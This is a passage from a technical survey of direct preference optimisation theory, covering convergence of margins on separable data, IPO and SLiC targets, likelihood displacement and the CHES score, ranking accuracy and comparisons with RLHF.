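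Their second theorem bounds the policy's shortfall in reward, after the penalty for leaving the reference model. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that score differences are bounded and that the compared pairs cover the relevant answers. The bound is the sum of the error from a limited policy class, the conformal uncertainty and a term proportional to $1/n_{\text{opt}}$, all multiplied by a coverage coefficient divided by $\beta$. Because $n_{\text{opt}}$ counts *unlabelled* pairs, the fast $1/n_{\text{opt}}$ rate does not describe how the bound shrinks with more human comparisons.

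The upper bound includes a conformal term of at least $(\gamma/\alpha)^2$, which more unlabelled pairs cannot remove. For $\gamma<\alpha/2$, Liu and colleagues prove that the method itself causes some of this error by deliberately underestimating preferences. They construct a case in which, with positive probability, the shortfall stays above a fixed level however large $n_{\text{opt}}$ becomes.

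The experiments tested the method with Qwen3-8B on rankings of six answers from the Nectar dataset. Compared with DPO, it reduced the average size of the prediction sets by 2.8% at the same target coverage. Pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, against 66.5% for DPO. The experiments used $\alpha=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$. A developer with pairs instead of rankings could not simply reuse these values, because training would then aim for a probability of 0.5 on every pair.

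## What happens when training runs to convergence

Most of the bounds on sample size assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which may be impossible with DPO. On some datasets, some small change to the weights always lowers the loss, so the margins keep growing as long as training continues.

To find where training converges under each loss, suppose the model can give one pair any margin without affecting other pairs. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the better answer, the expected DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the expected IPO loss at $2p-1$. The expected SLiC loss is lowest at a margin of 1 for any $p$ between one half and 1.

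| Share preferring the better answer | DPO margin | IPO margin | SLiC margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 | 1 or more |

DPO recovers the strength of the preference, IPO compresses strong preferences into a narrow range, and SLiC captures only which answer was preferred. The last row matters most in practice because many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every recorded preference unanimous.

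### Margins that never stop growing

A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every pair a positive margin. The persona data are almost certainly separable. Each behaviour has 1,000 statements and each embedding has 4,096 coordinates, so unless the embeddings are linearly dependent, a separating vector exists for any labels, even random ones. Moving further along that vector raises every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

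Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go instead. For the logistic loss and a small enough learning rate, they proved that

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin direction, the one a support vector machine finds. The hardest pairs have margins of about $\log t$, and the others grow at least as fast. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance between the current direction and the final one falls only as $1/\log t$.

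For the yes/no task with frozen embeddings, training to convergence brings both implicit-reward accuracy and ranking accuracy on the training pairs to 100%, which the theorems about early training could not guarantee. This happens because every margin eventually outgrows any starting preference for "Yes" or "No". The result holds for any embedding separation and any starting point, including models whose boundary begins on the wrong side. The model also eventually fits wrong labels perfectly.

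### How the achievable margin sets the speed

Let $h$ be the largest distance at which some boundary through the origin can keep every statement on its correct side. Once the total loss over all pairs is below $\log 2$, every margin is positive, and a short calculation in continuous time shows that the average loss $L$ satisfies

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\le-\beta^2\eta h^2L^2 .$$

The loss therefore falls at least as fast as $1/(\beta^2\eta h^2t)$, and doubling $h$ cuts the guaranteed time to reach a given small loss by about three quarters. In the idealised case with one embedding per group, $h$ is half the separation, so the guarantee depends on the square of the separation, as it does in early training. But late in training the margin is roughly $\log(2\beta^2\eta h^2t)$, so a larger $h$ adds a constant to the margin instead of multiplying it.

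With real embeddings, $h$ depends on the hardest statements and can be much smaller than the separation suggests. If the scatter on Llama-3.1-8B were equal in all 4,096 directions, $h$ would be about 9 for the behaviour with separation 18.26 and correct labels. Flipping a quarter of the labels would reduce it to about 1.3, because the model could fit the flipped statements only by using features peculiar to each one. The guaranteed time to reach a given loss would grow about 50-fold. The model learns what most labels have in common long before it fits the exceptions, which is one reason why stopping early protects against label noise.

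### The slow turn of the boundary

The perpendicular behaviours A and B, with separations of 4 and 1, show how slowly the direction settles. The first update points 14 degrees away from A's direction. In the limit, the margins of both behaviours have the same leading growth, so B's direction has four times as much weight as A's and the angle is 76 degrees. In the units used earlier for this example, the angle is 60 degrees at time 10, 68 degrees at time 100, and still only 73 degrees at time one million.

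A few unusual pairs can determine the final direction. In the earlier case, every preferred answer is both longer and more accurate, with separations of 4 for length and 1 for accuracy. Training for longer does not increase the weight on accuracy relative to length, because every update already points in the maximum-margin direction. If one pair in 1,000 is changed so that the accurate answer is the shorter one, the maximum-margin direction depends on accuracy alone. But in a numerical estimate, the model takes more than 4,000 times as long to order the exceptional pair correctly as it takes to give the others a margin of 2. When it first orders that pair correctly, the average loss is already about 0.001. If the exceptional pair were mislabelled, training to convergence would give the error the same influence.

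Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that the loss rose because the weights grew, not because the classifier got worse, and advise monitoring validation error instead of validation loss.

That advice carries over poorly to DPO. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, but doubling a reward margin squares the factor by which the ratio of two answers' probabilities has changed. The theorem also depends on the optimiser. On a small artificial dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, which is similar to the AdamW optimiser common in DPO training, had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

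### When one answer always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe how unlimited margins affect the policy. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this certainty requires an infinite score difference, $r(A)-r(B)$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of B to A by $e^{-(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$, so B's probability is zero for every $\beta$. Increasing $\beta$ normally keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but here it has no effect on the optimum. IPO avoids this by setting a target of 1 for the margin. The next table gives B's optimal probability when the reference model assigns each answer a probability of one half.

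| $\beta$ | DPO, 99% prefer A | DPO, 100% prefer A | IPO, 99% prefer A | IPO, 100% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10^{-20}$ | 0 | 0.006% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 39% | 0 | 48% | 48% |

With IPO, one dissenting annotator in a hundred gives almost the same result as unanimity. But at $\beta=0.1$, B still ends up with almost no probability. Because IPO's target is finite, $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to it.

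Limited data make the problem more common. If 80% of annotators prefer A, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time. When they do, DPO has no finite optimum for that pair if the model can fit it separately. A language model usually can't adjust one pair without changing others, and the other pairs may prevent the margin from growing. The argument is strongest for a very flexible model trained for a long time on few labels.

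Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three answers, A, B and C, each with its own parameter, and 18,000 steps of Adam. When A beat B and C, and B beat C, DPO put all the probability on A at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when regularisation was strong. In a second experiment, DPO took all the probability away from an answer that had never won. The dataset they print for this experiment compares only the other two answers, which would give the third answer's parameter no gradient, so they probably used a slightly different dataset.

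Training also approaches the optimum more slowly than the argument may suggest. After any finite time, the margin $m$ is finite and training has multiplied the ratio of B to A by $e^{-m/\beta}$. At a margin of 2, this factor is 0.14 for $\beta=1$ and 0.82 for $\beta=10$. In the idealised case, raising the margin from 2 to 4 takes nearly six times as many steps as raising it from 0 to 2. Stopping early therefore preserves some of $\beta$'s influence, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard remedy.

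*Alignment as Distribution Learning*, by Yun, Kim and colleagues, argues more broadly that the RLHF objective itself favours degenerate, deterministic solutions and that DPO inherits this fault. However, with finite rewards and a positive $\beta$, the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce, so it can become fully degenerate only if rewards are unbounded or the penalty vanishes. The paper proposes three other objectives and proves that the model learned with each approaches a target language model with an error of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, not training steps.

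### What a finite target does to the lead

IPO and SLiC also change what happens to well-separated behaviours. The table again uses the perpendicular A and B in the idealised case, with learning rates chosen so that training starts at the same speed under all three losses.

| Time | DPO margins, A / B | IPO margins, A / B | SLiC margins, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.05 |
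| 1 | 2.66 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.05 / 2.18 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 100 | 7.37 / 4.57 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Behaviour A leads behaviour B at first under all three losses. Under DPO, the lead stays at about 2.8 indefinitely. Under IPO and SLiC, it disappears once B reaches the target, so separation affects only how long a behaviour takes to reach the target. If training stops at time 0.1, changing the loss makes little difference to B.

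IPO can bring every margin to exactly 1 only if the model is flexible enough. A model with frozen embeddings is flexible enough when there are fewer statements than embedding dimensions, and gradient descent then finds the smallest weight change that brings every margin to 1. This solution also fits mislabelled pairs exactly, though with a limited margin.

### Rates when a finite optimum exists

Training converges much faster when the labels keep the optimum finite. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the loss of CPO, a DPO variant, converges to the global optimum at a rate of $1/T$ in $T$ steps if the margins are linear in the parameters. For a general network, it proves convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss may not be the lowest possible. The standard $1/T$ bound grows with the squared distance from the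 starting weights to the optimum, so it gives no guarantee when the optimum is at infinity.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proves linear convergence for a DPO loss that models flipped labels, so each step reduces the error by at least a fixed factor. The proof assumes that training starts near the true parameters and that the loss is strongly convex there, with curvature above some positive minimum. For ordinary DPO, the curvature for a pair with margin $m$ is proportional to $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at $m = 0$ and 0.00005 at $m = 10$. On separable data the curvature tends to zero, so no such minimum exists.

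*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that, for a finite list of answers, the DPO problem is convex and has a unique optimal policy if the data can include every answer and the reference model gives each one nonzero probability. Unlike IPO's optimum, this policy generally has no closed form. Even though it is unique, it may require infinite margins, for example when one answer always wins.

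### How the choice of answers changes the rate

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) gives the most precise rates. It studies one prompt and a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate parameter for each answer. The analysis assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the gradient uses the true preference probabilities instead of sampled labels. The error is the largest difference between a true reward gap and the model's reward margin.

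They compare three ways of choosing the two answers in a pair. The uniform sampler draws both at random from the whole list. The reward-guided mixture combines uniform pairs with pairs in which one draw favours high-reward answers and the other low-reward ones. Since nobody knows the true rewards, the policy-guided mixture uses the model's current implicit rewards instead.

| Sampler | Bound on the error after $T$ steps | Bound at $T=3$ | Steps to guarantee an error below one millionth |
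|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $0.588^T$ | 0.20 | 27 |
| Reward-guided mixture | $0.5^{2^T-1}$ | 0.008 | 5 |
| Policy-guided mixture | $0.611^{2^T-1}$ | 0.03 | 5 |

The mixtures weight each pair to offset differences in the slope of the sigmoid. Near the optimum, a pair's gradient is its error multiplied by this slope, which is 0.25 for equally good answers and 0.197 for a reward gap of 1. With uniform sampling, therefore, no single learning rate suits every pair. Sampling in proportion to one over the slope removes this difference. Because $1/\sigma'(z)=2+e^z+e^{-z}$, a uniform part and an exponential part together give exactly these proportions. One learning rate then cancels the linear part of the error for every pair, leaving only a term proportional to the error squared.

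Shi and colleagues also prove that the uniform sampler cannot match this speed. With three answers worth 0, 1/3 and 1, its error shrinks no faster than geometrically from any starting point near, but not at, the optimum. This holds for any learning rate up to twice the one in the upper bounds.

Rewards between 0 and 1 allow no preference stronger than 73 to 27, far from the case where one answer always wins. In the proof for the uniform sampler, each step multiplies the error by at most $2-8\sigma'_{\min}$, where $\sigma'_{\min}$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid. This factor is below 1 only if every slope exceeds one eighth, which excludes preferences stronger than about 85 to 15. A smaller learning rate might extend the result, but the proven convergence rates do not apply to nearly deterministic preferences.

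Noise removes much of the mixtures' advantage over uniform sampling. If the gradient has noise of scale $s$ below 1/576, the mixtures reach a typical error of at most $14s$ after about $\log(1/s)$ steps, though the policy-guided one needs an extra rejection step. At $s=0.001$, the error is at most 0.014 after six steps. Shi and colleagues have no matching lower bound for uniform sampling with noise, so they leave open whether the gap persists in theory, but it did persist in their simulations.

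For language models, they replaced uniform draws with draws from the current model and approximated the mixture by combining the current model's token scores with the reference model's. They trained for three rounds and used one reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. The table shows win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

| Method | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
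|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| DPO on the current model's answers | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Policy-guided mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the current model's answers. The mixture adds 2.4 points on the first dataset and 0.9 on the second, where the standard deviation across three seeds was 1.7. Yet the theory treats ordinary DPO and DPO on the current model's answers as the same uniform sampler with different underlying distributions. The experiment therefore supports using the current model's answers more strongly than it supports the quadratic rate. Shi and colleagues also warn that reward-model scores are not a sufficient evaluation.

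### Does better data speed up convergence?

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) study how the quality of the answers affects training. They state in one theorem that a gradient step raises an answer's probability if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model currently implies. The result holds for separate scores but can fail for probabilities, because they must add up to one. For example, if the best answer starts at 90% probability and rises further, an answer that wins 55% of its comparisons may lose probability.

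For convergence they use a simple model in which the prompt is a vector $x$, the ideal answer is the number $w^*\cdot x$, and the reward is minus the squared error. The policy is a normal distribution with mean $w_t\cdot x$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Each round minimises the DPO loss exactly and then makes the new policy the next reference model. If the sampled answers can take any value, then after $t$ rounds

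$$w_t-w^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}\,(w_0-w^*).$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\sigma_0^2=1$, $1/3$ of the original error remains after one round and $1/21$ after ten. The formula does not depend on answer quality, because exact minimisation reaches the same optimum from any data with full support.

Answer quality affects how easily gradient descent completes a round. Kim and colleagues compare two ordinary draws from the policy with a pair in which one answer is the best of $K$ draws. Let $\delta$ be the policy's error on a prompt divided by its standard deviation. For large $K$ and large $\delta$, the best-of-$K$ pair multiplies the curvature of the loss by about $(\delta^2+1)/2$, which is 5 at $\delta=3$. When $\delta$ is small, the curvature is at most three quarters of its value with two ordinary draws. In this model, $\delta$ shrinks during training. With $\beta=\sigma_0^2=1$, it falls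 from 3 to 1 in four rounds, and by then the curvature advantage has roughly disappeared. Their gradient result is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the gradient grows.

The idea was tested on an 8-billion-parameter model with the UltraFeedback dataset. When the preferred answers were replaced with the best of several model-written ones, the trained model won 52.7% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the original data. After a second round of training on answers from the improved model, the win rate against the same baseline was 58.6%. Because the second round also added training, the higher win rate can't be attributed to data quality alone.

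### One to three epochs

The usual one to three epochs come close to convergence only if the margins are large by the end. With frozen embeddings, $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.0008, three passes over the 2,000 statements of the two Llama-3.1-8B behaviours would bring their margins to about 1.3 and 0.15 in the idealised case. The less separated behaviour would need about 1,000 epochs to reach a margin of 4.6, where its loss is 0.01. In a run of only three epochs, the order of learning matters far more than the limiting direction.

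Full fine-tuning can reach the late stage of training much sooner. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with preferred answers from GPT-4o, the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, so even one epoch took the model well into that stage. The average training loss roughly indicates which stage a run has reached. If all margins were equal, a final loss of 0.5 would mean a margin of 0.43, where finite-step results are more relevant. A loss of 0.01 would mean a margin of 4.6, where further training on separable pairs mainly makes the policy more extreme.

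## Long answers that resemble each other

Most theorems about early training cover answers of a single token, but answers in real preference data often run to hundreds. The model predicts two one-token answers from the same embedding, so they share a softmax denominator, which drops out of their ratio. In a longer answer $y$, the model predicts the $j$-th token $y^{(j)}$ from the embedding $g_j$ of the prompt and all earlier tokens:

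$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_j\Big[w_{y^{(j)}}\cdot g_j-\log\sum_v e^{w_v\cdot g_j}\Big],$$

where $w_v$ is token $v$'s row in the unembedding matrix. Once two answers differ in one token, their later embeddings and denominators differ too. The denominators no longer cancel, so even with frozen embeddings DPO is no longer logistic regression.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) avoids this difficulty with a simplified model that has one feature vector for each whole answer and one normaliser for each prompt. The normaliser cancels, which makes the margin linear in the parameters again. Real language models normalise at every token, so this linear theory only approximates them.

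### Three parts of the token gradient

Im and Li derived what replaces the one-token equation when training changes only the unembedding matrix. Let $r(y)$ be the reward of a single token $y$, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since the start of training, and let $g^*$ be the embedding from which the model predicts it. In compact notation,

$$\tau\frac{dr(y)}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\Big[\sum_{u\in y_{w,i}}K(y,u)-\sum_{u\in y_{l,i}}K(y,u)\Big],$$

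$$K(y,u)=(g_u\cdot g^*)\,\big(\mathbf 1[u=y]-p+q\big).$$

Every token $u$ in the training answers acts on $y$ in proportion to the dot product of their embeddings, and the last bracket has three parts:

- The co-occurrence factor $\mathbf 1[u=y]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.
- The probability factor $p$ is the probability of $y$ in $u$'s context plus the probability of $u$ in $y$'s context. Im and Li print a minus sign between these terms, but expanding the derivative gives a plus.
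- The output-distribution factor $q$ measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. It multiplies the two probabilities of each vocabulary token and adds up the products.

With one-token answers, $q$ cancels between the preferred and the rejected token, and $p$ cancels when we subtract one token's reward from the other's. That leaves the factors of 2 and −2 in the earlier equation. With longer answers, the terms in $p$ and $q$ remain, and the probabilities in them change during training, so the equations no longer form a closed system in the margins. There are also far more interactions. If both answers have 200 tokens, the growth of the pair's own margin depends on 160,000 values of $K$.

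Im and Li prove no accuracy guarantee for this case. They expect correlations between embeddings to still matter, because a dot product between embeddings multiplies every term. But the sign of each interaction now also depends on the model's current predictions.

### How both answers can lose probability

Suppose two solutions to a maths problem differ in one digit and then continue with the same 20 tokens. The model gives the right digit a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40%. It gives each later token 90% after the right digit but only 60% after the wrong one, with a single alternative taking the rest. Assume also that matching positions have nearly identical embeddings and that different positions do not interact. The formula then gives these initial changes in log-probability, up to a common factor:

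| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The digit that differs | +0.80 | −1.20 |
| Each later token | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Total with 20 later tokens | −0.40 | −6.00 |

Both answers become less likely, but the margin grows because the rejected answer's likelihood falls more. DPO pushes each later token up in the preferred answer and down in the rejected one. Because the embeddings are so similar, each push affects both answers. The downward push is stronger because the model is less sure of these tokens after the wrong digit, which makes their gradient larger. The combined loss on the fourteen shared tokens outweighs the gain on the digit.

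*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence "gradient entanglement" and states it for a general model. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. A small DPO step changes the first log-probability in proportion to $\|a\|^2-a\cdot b$ and the second in proportion to $a\cdot b-\|b\|^2$. If $a$ has length 1, $b$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the changes are proportional to −0.6 and −2.4, so both answers become less likely. If the lengths are swapped, both become more likely.

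The paper suggests weighting the two gradients in inverse proportion to their norms. In the first case this doubles the weight on $a$, and the changes become +0.4 and −0.8. For a single pair and a small step, the correction never moves either answer in the wrong direction, but updates from other pairs can still do so.

### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss also falls. It credits an earlier paper, *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), with linking the problem to pairs that have a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with one prompt and one-token answers. Using prompts from the persona dataset, they fine-tuned three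 models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
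| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |

Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as in the first row. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

The frozen-embedding theory cannot produce this result for a single pair, because training with a frozen embedding raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, which always makes the preferred token more likely. But full training also moves the prompt's embedding, in the direction $w_{\text{No}}-w_{\text{Never}}$. Suppose these two rows differ in just one coordinate, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". Moving the embedding by one unit along that coordinate changes their logits by −1,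 −2 and +2. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 85%, 10% and 5%, they end at 45%, 2% and 53%. "No" has gone from 8.5 to 23 times as likely as "Never", so the margin has grown, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

Razin and colleagues' first theorem generalises the example by treating each embedding as a free parameter. For one-token answers, the preferred token's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger

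$$w_+\cdot w_-+\sum_{z}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;w_z\cdot(w_+-w_-),$$

where $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the rows of the preferred and the rejected token and $z$ runs over all other tokens. The first term measures how similar the two rows are. The second is large if likely alternatives point in the direction of the update.

### A similarity score for pairs

For longer answers, their theorem adds the dot products between the embeddings within the preferred answer and across the two answers. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Most of these coefficients turned out to be positive in practice, so Razin and colleagues set them all to 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

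$$\text{CHES}=H_+\cdot H_--\|H_+\|^2 .$$

$H_+$ and $H_-$ are the sums of the embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. CHES measures how similar two responses are and is unrelated to embedding separation, which compares groups of prompts. Answers in the persona task are one token long, which makes the two sums equal, so every pair scores exactly 0 whatever the separation.

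To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen at five levels of CHES. The preferred answers' log-probability always fell more at higher scores, and it rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. Neither edit distance nor the dot product of the answers' last embeddings predicted displacement. Pairs that differ by a few words can cause displacement, as *Smaug* suggests, but counting changed words is a poor way to find the pairs responsible in ordinary data.

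CHES also depends on the lengths of the two answers. If every dot product between token embeddings is 0.5, a pair with a 100-token preferred answer and a 150-token rejected one scores 2,500, and swapping the lengths gives −3,750. Razin and colleagues noticed this pattern in their data, but they did not include the difference in length among the two rival scores they tested. Part of CHES's success may therefore come from length alone.

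They trained models to refuse unsafe requests, sampling two answers per prompt from the model being trained and marking refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test prompts. Training only on the pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred answer's likelihood also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

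### What later work adds

Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it and describes a tendency for the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers to go to zero. In the training curves of *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred answer's log-probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found that late in DPO training the preferred answer's reward stopped growing while the rejected answer's fell sharply. Theorems that cover only the first few steps can therefore be correct about early training without describing the later decline.

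*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the logarithms in the loss as another cause. Lowering the rejected answer's probability from 0.010 to 0.005 adds 0.69 to the log-ratio, whereas raising the preferred answer's from 0.100 to 0.105 adds only 0.05. The first change therefore reduces the loss more, but gradient descent can change probabilities only through the model's weights, so the similarity of the answers still matters.

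*Smaug* proposed a remedy, DPOP, which penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* argues that DPOP shares DPO's problem, because the penalty disappears once the preferred answer is more likely than under the reference model, and the model can then lower the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely. DPOP also does not help when the model cannot represent the right scores. Gopalan and colleagues trained their three-answer model on 50 comparisons of B with C and five each of A with B and A with C. Under DPO, the probability of the best answer, A, fell from 33% to 21%, which put it last. DPOP and IPO produced the same wrong order.

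*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) reports that many preference losses share the same local update directions and differ only in their scalar weights. This would explain why Razin and colleagues also saw likelihood displacement with IPO. It also suggests that a remedy has to change either the balance between the two answers' gradients or the answer pairs.

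### Rankings that training leaves wrong

Even without displacement, a model can have a positive margin without ranking the preferred answer first. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, on widely used preference datasets. Most preference-tuned models scored below 60%. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, and three other models scored between 40% and 42%.

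Length explains part of this. Annotators often prefer longer answers, but each additional token lowers an answer's probability. When log-probabilities were divided by length, the four models scored 53% or 54%. The UltraFeedback results are hard to compare with the others because a prompt counted as correct only if the model ranked all four answers correctly, which happens by chance about 4% of the time.

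Chen and colleagues calculated that, with perfectly optimised training, Zephyr would rank about 99% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly (the median over a range of $\beta$). Across the four models, actual accuracy fell short of this ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points. The calculation treats the observed share of votes as the true preference, so it can overstate the ideal accuracy when a few raters vote unanimously.

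They then tracked the training of GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. When validation loss was lowest, the models correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had misranked, even though they had trained on these pairs. Most of the fall in loss came from larger margins on pairs that the models had ranked correctly from the start.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows how low the loss must go to correct a ranking. Let $c$ be the rejected answer's log-probability under the reference model minus the preferred answer's, so $c$ is positive when the reference model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

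The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the margin is at least $\beta c$, or equivalently when the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and the reference model gives the rejected answer's tokens probabilities 5% higher on average than the preferred answer's. Then $c=200\log 1.05\approx9.8$. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin must reach 0.98 and the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.32. The table gives other cases at the same $\beta$, with training times from the idealised formula $m+e^m-1\propto t$.

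| Rejected answer's lead, $c$ | How many times as likely it is | Loss needed | Training time, relative to $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4 | 0.626 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 | 1 |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.127 | 3 |
| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ | 0.007 | 56 |

These leads are large as ratios of whole answers, but small differences at each token can produce them. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that the hardest pairs to correct had much longer answers.

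*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) attributes the difficulty to weak gradients, saying that the sigmoid moves towards saturation when the reference model misranks a pair. That cannot be true at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight. But a badly misranked pair's margin must grow further before the pair changes order, and the weight falls as the margin grows. For a pair with $c=20$, the weight has fallen to 0.12 by the time its order is about to change.

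*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* points out that the RLHF optimum can leave the rejected answer ahead. With one label per pair, DPO keeps pushing the preferred answer up even in those cases, so a flexible enough model would eventually rank every pair correctly, but Chen and colleagues' models began to overfit long before that. IPO can leave pairs misranked even at zero loss, because its target for the change in the log-ratio is $1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$, any pair with $c$ above 5 stays misranked.

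The same limit affects Im and Li's guarantee for many concepts, which covers training until margins lie between 0.027 and 1.10. At $\beta=0.1$, training to these margins is certain to correct a ranking only if the rejected answer is at most 1.3 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, and it cannot correct the ranking if that ratio is above about 59,000.

Chen and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages may not describe current models. But Theorem 4.1 follows directly from the definition of the loss and applies to any model trained with DPO.

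### What the margin leaves open

A reward margin determines only how much the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes, and when answers are long, those two make up a negligible share of what the model might write. If a 200-token answer has an average token probability of 0.7, its total probability is about $10^{-31}$. Even if training made it a million times more likely, the model would almost never produce it.

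The model's output depends on how updates to these rare texts affect all other texts. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for this effect but say it is difficult to characterise in general which answers become more likely. A theorem about margins does not address this question, even if it covers new pairs as well as training pairs.

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the quality of generated text by having GPT-4 judge 500 answers from Pythia-2.8B at different stages of DPO. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling then, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training while the model's answers got worse.

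## Reward models and reinforcement learning

Many developers use RLHF, an older two-stage method, instead of DPO. Im and Li expect embedding separation to have similar effects in RLHF because the two methods share an optimal policy, but they say the question needs further investigation. The shared optimum does not settle the question, because separation affects how fast a model learns and two methods can approach the same optimum at very different speeds.

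Take a prompt with two answers, where the better answer's true score is 1 point higher and the reference model gives it probability $p$. Both methods have the same optimum. If the log-odds between the two answers are the only parameter, the slopes of the two objectives at the start of training are

$$\text{DPO: } \beta\big(\sigma(1)-\tfrac12\big)\qquad\qquad\text{reinforcement learning: } p(1-p).$$

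At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's slope is 0.023 for every $p$, as long as the dataset contains the pair. The slope for reinforcement learning falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.0001 at $p=0.0001$, a factor of 2,500, because reinforcement learning uses the policy's own answers, which rarely include the better answer when $p$ is small.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that where the answers come from explains much of this difference. If DPO draws its pairs during training from a suitable mixture of the current and reference models, its gradient approximates that of the reinforcement-learning objective. The approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows. When the implicit reward differences are off by up to 0.5, widening the reward range from 1 to 4 raises the bound on one error coefficient about 14-fold.

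### Separation in the reward model

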